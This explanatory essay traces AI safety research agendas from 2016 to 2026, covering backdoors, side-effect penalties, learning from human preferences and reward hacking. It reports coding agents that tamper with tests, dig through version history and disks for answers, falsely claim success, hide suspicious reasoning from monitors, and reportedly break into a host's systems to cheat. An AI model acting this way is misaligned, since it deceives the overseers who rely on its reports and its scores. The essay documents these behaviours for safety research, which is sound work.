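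The remaining monitoring problem is hidden functionality. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping doctored examples into the training data, so that a face recognition system opens the door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Models can also gain abilities that nobody intended. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as it grew larger, without being explicitly trained to. The paper proposes a contest in which some researchers plant backdoors and others look for them, which would also show how sensitive the detection methods are.

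The alignment section of the 2021 list has five problems. One is value learning, the attempt to measure things like wellbeing, which clicks and viewing time capture badly. Another is getting a system to act on the values it has learned, since it may understand them without following them. Proxy gaming is a new name for reward hacking, and the example is again the boat-racing agent, this time described as going the wrong way and catching fire. For unintended consequences, one suggestion is to build agents that prefer actions they can reverse. The strangest of the five is value clarification, building systems that can do moral philosophy at an expert level. A first test might be a high score in the philosophy olympiad.

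Systemic safety, which parts of the paper call external safety, applies machine learning to the conditions in which people use AI. Its two problems are defending computers, for instance by detecting intruders or repairing insecure code, and helping political and military leaders make better decisions in a crisis. Researchers could test a forecasting system by giving it only the information available before a historical event and seeing whether it predicts what happened.

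### What changed after 2016

Hendrycks and colleagues present robustness and parts of alignment as extensions of the 2016 paper. Reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift are easy to recognise in the new list. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own headings, but traces of them remain in the advice on teaching agents to obey constraints and on checking statements that people can't quickly verify. Much of monitoring and all of systemic safety are new. The new list also covers attackers, reversing the 2016 decision by Amodei and colleagues to leave deliberate misuse to other researchers.

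The 2021 list also gives a researcher entering the field more choice than the 2016 paper, but less instruction on where to begin. Instead of proposing experiments, as the 2016 paper did, it offers several directions in a paragraph, often in a single sentence each, with references to work already under way. There was far more of this work to cite by 2021, and the paper's bibliography runs to more than 200 items.

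Most of the 2016 examples concerned a robot trained by reinforcement learning. Hendrycks explained why the 2021 list moved away from this in *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Most machine learning researchers studied deep learning, which trains large neural networks, often on text or images, and did not use the equations and algorithms specific to reinforcement learning. He still expected that an existential catastrophe would probably require an agent that could competently carry out a sequence of decisions. But he thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside the toy grids and simulated robots that reinforcement learning relied on. For example, they can look for a backdoor in an image classifier, which takes no actions.

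Hendrycks had started gathering ideas for the list five years earlier, but he had to rethink it after GPT-3 appeared. He said that a version written in autumn 2020 would have been far more confused, because he took about a year to get his bearings after the model's release.

### A third of the field

The turn to deep learning suited Hendrycks's plan to expand safety research. He told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that he wanted over a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety. He thought that the listed problems needed thousands of researchers, and that the main discussions therefore could not stay within effective altruism, a small movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Many people in the movement worried about existential risk.

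He argued that research agendas concerned only with AGI would attract too few people in time. Researchers who would not guard against existing risks would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. A large community could make safety methods cheaper, which would make companies more likely to adopt them. It could also produce the many small improvements that reliable systems require, which he did not expect from "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions". He proposed attracting people with interesting problems and making safety work prestigious, instead of relying on "alignment philosophy arguments". He also told alignment specialists to stop sneering at colleagues whose work helped both present and future systems.

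The paper's wording followed from this plan. The authors avoided the term "AGI", which Hendrycks called a nonstarter for most academics and many researchers in industry. They kept existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. They were equally careful with a common worry among alignment researchers that a trained model might develop a goal that differs from its training objective. The paper introduces this worry with a maxim from systems theory that when a system divides a task among its parts, the parts' own goals tend to come first. Hendrycks expected readers to find this framing more convincing.

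He then explained to the newsletter's readers how each problem related to existential risk. His reasons for six of the problems appear here beside the printed reasons.

| Problem | Reason printed by Hendrycks and colleagues | Reason given in the Alignment Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Attackers can fool classifiers and slip past systems that detect intruders or malware. | A strong optimiser will exploit errors in a learned objective. |
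| Black swans and tail risks | Rare events cause car crashes and market collapses. | A powerful agent in a novel situation could start pursuing the wrong goal with full force. |
| Anomaly detection | Operators need early warning of hazards and misuse. | Detectors could catch deceptive or rogue AI systems and engineered microorganisms. |
| Honest outputs | People need to know when to trust a model and when to override it. | Honesty helps prevent a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. |
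| Value clarification | New technology raises ethical questions that nobody has settled. | Humanity could lock in bad values, or spread a moral catastrophe "across the cosmos". |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | Attackers could seize control of AI systems or damage power grids. | The spread of stolen advanced models might be worse than nuclear proliferation. |

Adversarial robustness matters for AI safety because an agent searching for highly rated plans can find the ones that its rating model gets wrong. Suppose that engineers train a neural network to predict how much people would value a plan, and that true values run from 0 to 10. The network is nearly right about 999 plans in every 1,000 but overrates the remaining one by 50 points. A person who picks a plan at random will seldom run into the error. An agent that compares 5,000 random plans has a better than 99 per cent chance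 of meeting at least one overrated plan, and it will then choose an overrated plan because no accurately rated one can score as high. It does this without any wish to cheat, simply by searching for a high score, much as an attacker searches for an image that a classifier gets wrong. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, later stated this kind of concern openly. It wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the weakness to attack shared by all current systems "poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals".

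The printed reasons hint at more danger than the table suggests. In the passage on proxy gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues say that learned objectives must withstand optimisers. They mention agents that seek power or try to preserve themselves, and they describe simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever a monitor was checking them. They also warn that advanced systems might deceive people to win their approval. A specialist would recognise all of these dangers at once, but the paper hardly ever says how much damage they could do.

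### The appendix

The scale of the possible damage does appear in an appendix, where the authors rate each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness (how little research it receives) and tractability (how much progress to expect from more research). A problem scores one for importance if progress would reduce the risk of catastrophes, two if it would directly affect "potential permanent catastrophes", and three if those catastrophes are "more plausible". No problem on the list scores below two for importance. A reader of the appendix could therefore learn that the authors thought all twelve problems bore directly on permanent catastrophe, though they don't argue there that such a catastrophe is likely.

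Defensive cybersecurity gets the top score for both neglectedness and tractability. Value clarification is equally neglected but has the lowest score for tractability. Adversarial robustness is the least neglected problem, since it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. The ratings estimate what one additional researcher could achieve. The authors warn that not everyone should follow them, because a neglected problem would soon become crowded. They add that newcomers may do more good on a popular problem where they can start work immediately than on one that still lacks a clear approach.

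The appendix also contains a strategy for the community, in language that owes something to the Department of Defense, whose risk categories the authors had adapted. It has four parts:

- "force management", or training people to build safety measures into advanced systems and operate them;
- research, including work to make safety methods cheaper to adopt;
- protocols and standards, such as the expectation that developers let people attack a system to find its faults;
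- partnerships between universities, industry and government.

### The motive stated openly

In 2022, Hendrycks published two companions to the 2021 paper that give the reasons it left out. In the Pragmatic AI Safety posts, written for online forums, he and the student Thomas Woodside argue for reducing existential risk with the ordinary methods of machine learning research. They explain in the fifth post that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They revisit many of the same problems, with existential risk as the stated motive, and add others, including how to make AI systems averse to gaining power.

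The fifth post also discusses recruitment openly. It says machine learning researchers are easy to interest in honest AI, and it gives community building as one reason to study adversarial robustness. Backdoor research was not usually considered safety work, so the authors saw a chance to steer that field towards work on existential risk and to help safety researchers advance their careers in it.

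Each problem also comes with criticisms, some of them severe, though the authors don't endorse them all. An anomaly detector may catch a rogue system only when it is already unstoppable. Planted backdoors may not resemble the deception a model would develop on its own. Few armies would want a system that avoids power. The 2021 paper has no criticism this blunt of the problems it lists.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, put the motive into a conventional research paper. They express the risk from a given hazard with a rough equation, in which the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact:

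*risk* = *hazard* × *exposure* × *vulnerability* / *ability to cope*

If people lose control of a powerful system, they may be unable to cope, and the risk then has no upper limit. Hendrycks and Mazeika also measure reliability in "nines". An event with probability *p* of going well has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 per cent gives one nine and 99.99 per cent gives four. If humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding a permanent catastrophe each year, it will last about 1,000 years on average, and one more nine raises that to about 10,000. They argue that engineers can't settle for an acceptable failure rate with existential risk, as they can with many products, because a single failure is permanent.

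Hendrycks and Mazeika's other main concern is that safety research can make AI more capable in general, which they call a capabilities externality. More accurate image classifiers, for example, also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could raise an anomaly detection score just by building a better classifier, and the world might be no safer. They ask researchers to measure both safety and general capabilities, and to show that safety improved more than it would have anyway. They are wary of training models on users' preferences for the same reason, since users prefer smarter models. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had argued for work on scalable oversight partly because it would probably help reinforcement learning in general, which is a drawback by the 2022 standard.

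This standard matters more if Hendrycks's plan succeeds, because thousands of researchers who came for the interesting problems would have no particular reason to avoid advancing capabilities. The 2021 paper did not give them a test to apply. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer one, an "x-risk sheet" of questions that researchers can answer about their own papers. Among other things, researchers describe a future scenario in which their work could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life" and explain how it might bring dangerous AI closer.

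The 2021 paper gives machine learning researchers problems to work on and a respectable reason to do so, while its companions help people who already worry about existential risk choose among those problems. The fifth Pragmatic AI Safety post omits specific project ideas for most areas and refers readers to the 2021 paper for them. The path from the 2021 paper to the companions is less clear, since a reader would have to find them independently or hear about them through the workshops and the course that later developed around the four areas.

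### Writing for two audiences

Much of the case for writing two versions is that people can agree that a problem matters without agreeing why. *More Is Different for AI* contrasts an "Engineering" view of the risks from machine learning with a "Philosophy" view. People with either view think misaligned objectives are an important problem that is likely to get worse. The Engineering view rests on examples such as Facebook's recommender system, and the Philosophy view on conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A paper that depended on Bostrom's arguments would lose readers who were ready to work on the problem without them. The published reasons are also good ones, since a malware detector that resists attack is worth having even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

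Hendrycks was open about his motive. He explained the omission in a public newsletter soon after the paper appeared, and *X-Risk Analysis* came out about nine months later.

The reason for studying a problem affects how people study it. *More Is Different for AI* says the Engineering and Philosophy views make "wildly different predictions" about the main risks and how to address them. In adversarial robustness, for example, if a person can look at the attacked image, it makes some sense to study only tiny changes, because the person would notice large ones. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that no person may be checking when one AI system optimises an objective encoded in another, so the changes can be any size. The 2021 paper recommends studying larger and unforeseen attacks, but a researcher who knows only the reasons it states has less cause to follow that advice when the narrower problem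 is popular and easier to publish on. The fifth Pragmatic AI Safety post repeats the criticism that most of the field still concentrated on particular small changes to images.

Leaving out the catastrophic motive also weakens the argument for it, because academic readers can't find faults in reasoning that a paper doesn't contain. The claims about treacherous turns and locked-in values would have benefited from hostile reviewers. Some readers may also feel misled when they discover that one of the authors had a larger purpose. Hendrycks's openness with specialists helps defend him against a charge of deception, but it also makes other readers more likely to discover that purpose.

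The case for saying little about existential risk depends largely on whether open talk of it would have driven researchers away. Hendrycks offered no survey or experiment to show that it would, and relied on his judgement of a community he knew well. Karnofsky's conversations in 2016 had suggested that many researchers were broadly supportive once somebody raised the subject. The speaker who gave *Opening Remarks* at a later workshop for mainstream machine learning researchers took the opposite approach to Hendrycks's and told them directly that AGI was no longer difficult to imagine. This would have been harder to say in 2016, or even in 2021, so the case for saying little probably weakened as the systems improved.

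Hendrycks later stated the catastrophic motive in some places but not others. By 2023 he directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose ML Safety Newsletter was meant to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". That May, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2023) summarised the 2021 paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The summary began with the Boeing crashes and referred to "high-consequence failures", without mentioning extinction. His later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is more direct about the motive. In an endorsement printed in the book, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak calls it the most comprehensive exposition of the case that AI raises catastrophic risks.

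## What research grew from the listed problems

Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment for each of their five problems that researchers could start immediately, and within eighteen months researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published work on several of the problems. Since then, side effects have been studied mainly by a small group of safety researchers, while reward hacking has become a common fault in commercial coding assistants.

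### A shared set of test worlds

Machine learning research often speeds up once everybody can compare results on the same benchmark, as happened in image recognition with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), all at DeepMind, wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* to provide a similar benchmark for safety. They built boards of at most ten squares by ten, on which an agent moves one square at a time. It usually gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. Because the boards are so simple, a failure has few possible explanations. They also reasoned that an algorithm that misbehaves on these boards is unlikely to behave well in more complicated environments.

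Each board has two scores. The agent sees only its reward, while a second, hidden score measures what the designers wanted. On the boards for safe exploration and distributional shift, the two scores are the same. On the boards for side effects and reward hacking, they differ, so an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

On the side-effects board, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), one of several recent papers that still use these boards, reports that the shortest route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, because the hidden score deducts 10 points for a cornered box. The longer route earns 43 on both, so an agent that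 maximises its reward corners the box.

Leike and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores wherever these differed from the reward. This was almost guaranteed, since neither algorithm had any way to work out the hidden score. They conceded that the test could seem unfair, but replied that real designers also leave out much of what they want.

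*AI Safety Gridworlds* was more open about its motive than the 2016 paper had been. The researchers wrote that they had chosen the problems with very powerful agents in mind, including artificial general intelligence. They left out scalable oversight because it was harder to express as a gridworld, though they did not think it unimportant.

### Side effects

Besides choosing a state to compare an agent's effects against, Krakovna and colleagues had to decide how to measure the difference. Earlier work on safe exploration suggested checking whether the agent can still get back to the comparison state. But an agent can't get back whether it has broken one vase or a hundred, so the penalty is the same in both cases, and after breaking the first vase the agent has no reason to spare the others.

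Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. Let reach(*s*, *x*) be 1 if the agent can get from state *s* to state *x* and 0 if it can't. The penalty for being in state *s* when it could have been in *s′* is then:

*d*(*s*, *s′*) = average over all states *x* of max(reach(*s′*, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. With all three intact, the agent can reach all eight states, since it can break any of the vases. After it breaks one vase, only four states remain reachable, and the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it breaks all three, only one remains, and the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. The older test gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

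Krakovna and colleagues also fixed the flaw that made an agent rescue a vase and then put it back where it would break. They compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so the penalty for a change applies once, when the agent makes it. Combined with relative reachability, this avoided all the bad incentives they tested for. They called avoiding those incentives a bare minimum and did not claim to have solved the problem.

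*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) took the idea further. Its penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

*total reward* = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could go on to achieve on the *i*th of *N* other goals. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer doesn't need to know which other goals matter. According to the abstract, reprinted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), randomly generated goals were enough to make agents cautious and still effective. A likely reason is that breaking something tends to make many goals harder to achieve.

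These results came from boards with a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the nonprofit Partnership on AI built a much harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It turns Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, into a game with billions of states. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and any green cells it disturbs count as side effects. The first agents trained on it played well but caused many side effects.

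Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, academics at Oregon State University, took up the problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), testing the penalty on four SafeLife tasks. They used only one other goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration, and compared their agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent | Side effects as a share of the unpenalised agent's |
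|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |

The gains were uneven, and Turner and colleagues measured them in the same environments where the agents had trained. A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself. But when cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. When the new penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

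The people working on this problem knew one another's work well. The acknowledgements in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) include Turner, Wainwright and Stuart Armstrong, who had between them produced a rival method and SafeLife, as well as some of the earliest writing on low-impact agents. Work on the problem has continued on a modest scale. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable utility penalty to language model agents, using scores from a group of overseers in place of the other goals.

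Language models do not avoid side effects by default either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the DeepMind boards into text and tested four models on them, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. The prompt gave the board, the available moves and the symbol that represented the model, but did not explain the goal or the rewards. On the box board, the models' average reward exceeded their hidden score by 6.4 to 9.5 points. The largest possible penalty for trapping the box is 10 points, so the models must have trapped it in most episodes, though Çağatan and Zhao did not consider the gap large. However, nothing in the prompt suggested that the box mattered.

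### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues had expected reward hacking to become more common as agents grew more complex, and coding agents have since borne this out.

Companies train coding agents by reinforcement learning on real software projects. The agent gets a copy of a project from before its programmers fixed a bug, and it earns a reward if its own fix passes hidden tests. It can earn the reward by working out a fix, tampering with the tests, or finding the programmers' fix on the machine and copying it.

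METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented many cases of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 model. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported similar behaviour in other models and judged that it was "not isolated to any one model or developer". Telling the model to stop had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's figures for one set of prompts. The model hacked in 80 per cent of runs both with the original prompt and when told not to cheat. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it hacked in 95 per cent. The differences may be due to chance, but none of the wordings tested brought the rate below 70 per cent.

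In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents would look for the solution even when there was none to find. The study ran each agent three times on twenty difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system. Gui cut off the network and removed all later versions of the code from the project's history, but nearly every model still searched for the solution. Typically, an agent made an honest attempt, got stuck, and then looked for later changes in the project's history. It then searched deleted material in the version-control system's internal storage, and finally the whole disk. Agents rarely searched for the solution on easier problems.

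Gui's results show that the behaviour is widespread among models, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke it. The most serious category is also broad. It includes listing the packages installed on the machine, which an honest programmer might well do when repairing a program's link to an outside library, one of the tasks. For ordinary use, Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce, which found severe misconduct, such as flagrantly false claims of success, in nearly 2 per cent of the real coding sessions it examined.

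Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter Secure AI Now, reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

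Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists a study by the coding company Cursor, which found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models, and *SpecBench*, which found the reverse. There is better evidence that the cheating has become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

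As in 2016, most of the remedies have a known weakness. Developers can close loopholes in the tests, but more capable models find new ones. They can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it and keep hacking. A stranger method is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to hack in defiance of instructions. Anthropic developed this after finding that models which learned to hack rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Nobody fully understands why the method works, and it too has gaps.

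Çağatan and Zhao studied the same failure on a board small enough to follow every move. In their version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow that gave points, and it described this back-and-forth movement in its written reasoning. Its hidden score averaged 12.7, against 48.4 for a Qwen model that completed laps. The researchers then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward of several boards, which widened the gap between visible reward and hidden score. The models were initially competent enough to settle quickly on a rewarding strategy, before they found a safer one. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did no better.

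### Scalable oversight

The best-known work on scalable oversight, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), appeared a year after the list. Three of its six authors were at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. They included Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on the list, and Jan Leike, who is listed first on the gridworlds paper. Amodei told Wiblin that the method addressed both oversight and reward hacking because it replaces the hand-written reward with one learned from people.

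The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If two clips score *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is:

*e*^*A* / (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*)

If two clips have scores of 3 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that the person will choose the first is about 88 per cent. If the person keeps choosing the second, training moves the scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the predicted score, and the next clips come from its new behaviour. The person therefore sees the results of a slightly wrong reward early and can correct it.

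Training a system with human judgements took surprisingly little of the person's time. Amodei said that learning an Atari game took about 10 million steps of play but only a few thousand human judgements. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from a few hundred judgements, which took roughly half an hour of clicking.

Amodei wanted the paper to show sceptical colleagues that concrete safety work was possible. Some were persuaded, but others told him that it was machine learning and that they didn't see what it had to do with AGI. The second group had a point, since the method was useful to anyone who wanted a system to do something hard to specify. Companies later used the method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots, and it became the most widely used research to come out of the five problems.

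Learned reward models also created a new opportunity for reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao note that chatbots trained with these models often learn to exploit their errors, and give flattery by OpenAI's models as an example. The 2016 paper had warned that learned rewards could be fooled.

The term "scalable oversight" has changed meaning since 2016, when the difficulty was mainly that the user lacked time to check everything. Overman and Bayati use the term for weaker but trustworthy overseers supervising systems that may be more capable. More time would not necessarily help such an overseer. Much of the research they survey was designed for this harder problem. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, people break a question that is too hard to judge into parts they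 can judge.

### Safe exploration

Researchers in control theory and robotics were working on safe exploration long before 2016. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* cites a 1999 textbook on constrained decision processes, the mathematics behind much of this work. The 2016 paper had proposed a shared set of environments full of dangers, and OpenAI released one, Safety Gym, in 2019. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei built it, giving safety as their reason. In Safety Gym, simulated robots move to a target, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards.

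Safety Gym keeps danger separate from the task. A robot earns reward for the task and incurs a cost whenever it does something dangerous, and it must keep its average cost below a limit. One standard way to train it is to maximise this quantity:

*reward* − λ · (*cost* − *limit*)

The algorithm adjusts λ during training. If the limit is 25 and the robot's average cost is 40, the algorithm raises λ, which penalizes danger more heavily, until the average falls to 25. If the robot becomes more cautious than the limit requires, the algorithm lowers λ. The designer only has to say how much danger is acceptable, which is easier than guessing how many points to deduct for a collision. In the first tests, robots trained for reward alone did the tasks well but ran into hazards, while those trained with a limit were safer but earned less reward.

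The format suited academics because it gave an established branch of reinforcement learning a common test with clear scores. But it requires the designer to know in advance what counts as dangerous. In the side-effects problem the designer doesn't know this, which Turner and colleagues gave as a reason for not using constraints. Their own agents could still make serious mistakes while learning, though.

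The modern language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested came close to the maximum score on DeepMind's safe-exploration board, where the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. This result is weak evidence about exploration, because the models did not have to learn the task by trial and error. They had presumably learned about water from text, much as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested learning about tigers from a book.

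### Distributional shift

Distributional shift also had a literature of its own, and the gridworlds paper credits the problem to a 2009 book. One influential line of work began soon after the list, when Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* in October 2016. An image classifier normally gives each possible label a probability, and the baseline treats the highest of these as a measure of how familiar the image is. If a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the image is probably of a kind it was trained on, but if it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a person should check the image.

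Hendrycks and Gimpel scored the method by how often a familiar image gets a higher value than an unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It beat guessing on a range of tasks, even though the probabilities were often far too high. Other researchers then had a simple method to improve on and a score for measuring improvement, and many papers followed. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that detecting a model's errors was of great concern to AI safety, and cited the 2016 list.

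Researchers did much of the later work on distribution shift for other reasons. WILDS, a benchmark released in 2021 by a Stanford-led team, collects ten datasets where shift causes practical problems. One tests whether a system that finds tumours still works on tissue slides from a new hospital. Doctors had already run into this problem themselves. Rogero describes a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, in which a system trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

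DeepMind's board for distributional shift moves a pool of lava after training, to see whether an agent still finds a safe way round. Language models do badly on it, with Çağatan and Zhao reporting average scores between −54.7 and −6.5, where about 40 is possible. But these models had never trained on the original layout, so they had not learned a route that the change could disrupt. Çağatan and Zhao traced GPT-5-mini's failures to mistakes about where it was on the board, such as moving up when it was beneath the lava. For language models, the board seems to measure spatial reasoning more than the effect of distributional shift.

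### Why some problems drew more researchers

A natural explanation for these differences is that academics chose problems that already had a literature and a benchmark, regardless of how relevant they were to catastrophe. A doctoral student can take a public dataset, improve on the best score and publish the result. Distributional shift and safe exploration fit this explanation well, as does adversarial robustness, which the 2021 list rated its least neglected problem. Critics of problem lists similarly argue that tractable problems crowd out important ones.

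Side effects are a counterexample, since a benchmark alone was evidently not enough. The problem had a free benchmark by the end of 2017 and a much richer one two years later, along with precise definitions and unsolved puzzles, but most of the prominent work still came from a few people who already knew one another.

Interest in reward hacking in language models did not depend on benchmarks, which came later. METR described the behaviour in June 2025, and several tests for it, including *ImpossibleBench*, *EvilGenie* and *SpecBench*, appeared between October 2025 and May 2026. Learning from human preferences did not depend on a safety benchmark either.

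Usefulness outside safety research explains more of the pattern. Hospitals need systems that work on new patients, chatbot companies needed a way to train for qualities they couldn't write down, and a coding agent that fakes its results is a poor product. In 2018 few companies had an agent that could do much incidental damage, so few needed a remedy for side effects. This explanation rests on a handful of prominent works, and a proper count of papers on each problem could overturn it. If it is right, practical demand does not always lead researchers away from catastrophic risk, because reward hacking is both a commercial nuisance and one of the failures that worried Bostrom and Karnofsky.

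### Work the list caused and work it renamed

A citation shows that an author knew of the 2016 paper, but the author might have done the same work without it. "AI Safety Gridworlds" is more informative because it gives a source for seven of its eight problems. It credits side effects to the 2016 list, reward hacking to a post about the boat race that Jack Clark and Amodei published later that year, and safe exploration and distributional shift to older academic work. So even researchers close to the list treated safe exploration and distributional shift as older work that the list had renamed.

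There is better evidence that the list led to work on side effects and oversight. Krakovna and colleagues cite the list in their opening sentence as a reason to care about side effects. Amodei told Wiblin that he and others had written follow-up papers to carry out its agenda, and he discussed the human preferences paper as an example.

But many of the people who took up these two problems had helped with the list. Its acknowledgements thank Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, three of the five people who developed relative reachability, for detailed feedback. They also thank Geoffrey Irving, who later proposed debate. Armstrong had written about low-impact agents in 2012, and Christiano's essays on overseeing AI date from 2015. The list may have encouraged these researchers and given them something to cite, but they were already interested, and some of the work would probably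 have appeared without it.

The recent studies of reward hacking depended less on the list. Gui wrote that the project began with building training environments for coding agents, not as a study of cheating. The cheating turned up in the records of what the agents did, and anybody who looked at those records would have found it, whatever they called it. People now also apply the term "reward hacking" to older findings. Rogero counts the pneumonia system as a case of it, although in the list's 2016 terms it is at least as much a case of distributional shift.

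Hendrycks may be the clearest example of the list influencing someone outside the original circle. Within four months of its release, he cited it in a paper on a problem that machine learning researchers already recognised, and gave safety as a reason for the work. He says he began collecting ideas for the 2021 list at about the same time.

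## Workshops, courses and grants organised around the lists

A researcher who wants to work on a problem from one of the lists still needs somewhere to publish the work and someone to fund it. Workshop organisers can copy a list's headings into a call for papers, teachers can give each heading a week of lectures, and funders can make projects under the headings eligible for grants. A machine learning researcher new to safety can then get a publication, a credential or a salary for following a suggestion in a paper.

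Workshops tend to come first because they are cheap to run. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at a few large annual conferences, including ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018). Independent organisers can run workshops alongside the main programme, usually for a day, with their own topic and reviewers. A workshop paper is less prestigious than a main-programme paper but easier to get accepted, and its author meets others working on the same problem.

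### A workshop older than the list

Jacob Steinhardt announced the first of these workshops, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", on 5 April 2016, eleven weeks before he and his coauthors released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It took place at ICML in New York on 23 June, two days after the paper's release. His call for papers (*CfP*, 2016) had three headings. Robustness meant coping with new or hostile inputs, adaptation meant detecting and adjusting to changes in the environment, and monitoring meant enabling people to judge whether a large system still worked and to intervene if it did not.

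The call gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as reasons for wanting reliable systems and did not mention superintelligence, but the organisers' hope that AI would be "robust and beneficial in the long run" echoed the title of the 2015 open letter. Two of the six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI, and the others were academics from Stanford, Oregon State and Cambridge. So mainstream researchers and people worried about superintelligence did not need the paper to bring them together, because they were already organising a workshop under headings both could accept.

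The workshop ran again at NIPS in Barcelona that December. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016), posted in September, had five headings, including two new ones, awareness and value learning. Awareness meant a system's ability to recognise when it can no longer make reliable predictions. Value learning covered how to learn an objective that reflects what people want and how to act while unsure of it. The introduction also raised concerns about autonomous systems deployed on a scale where human monitoring becomes infeasible, a problem close to scalable oversight.

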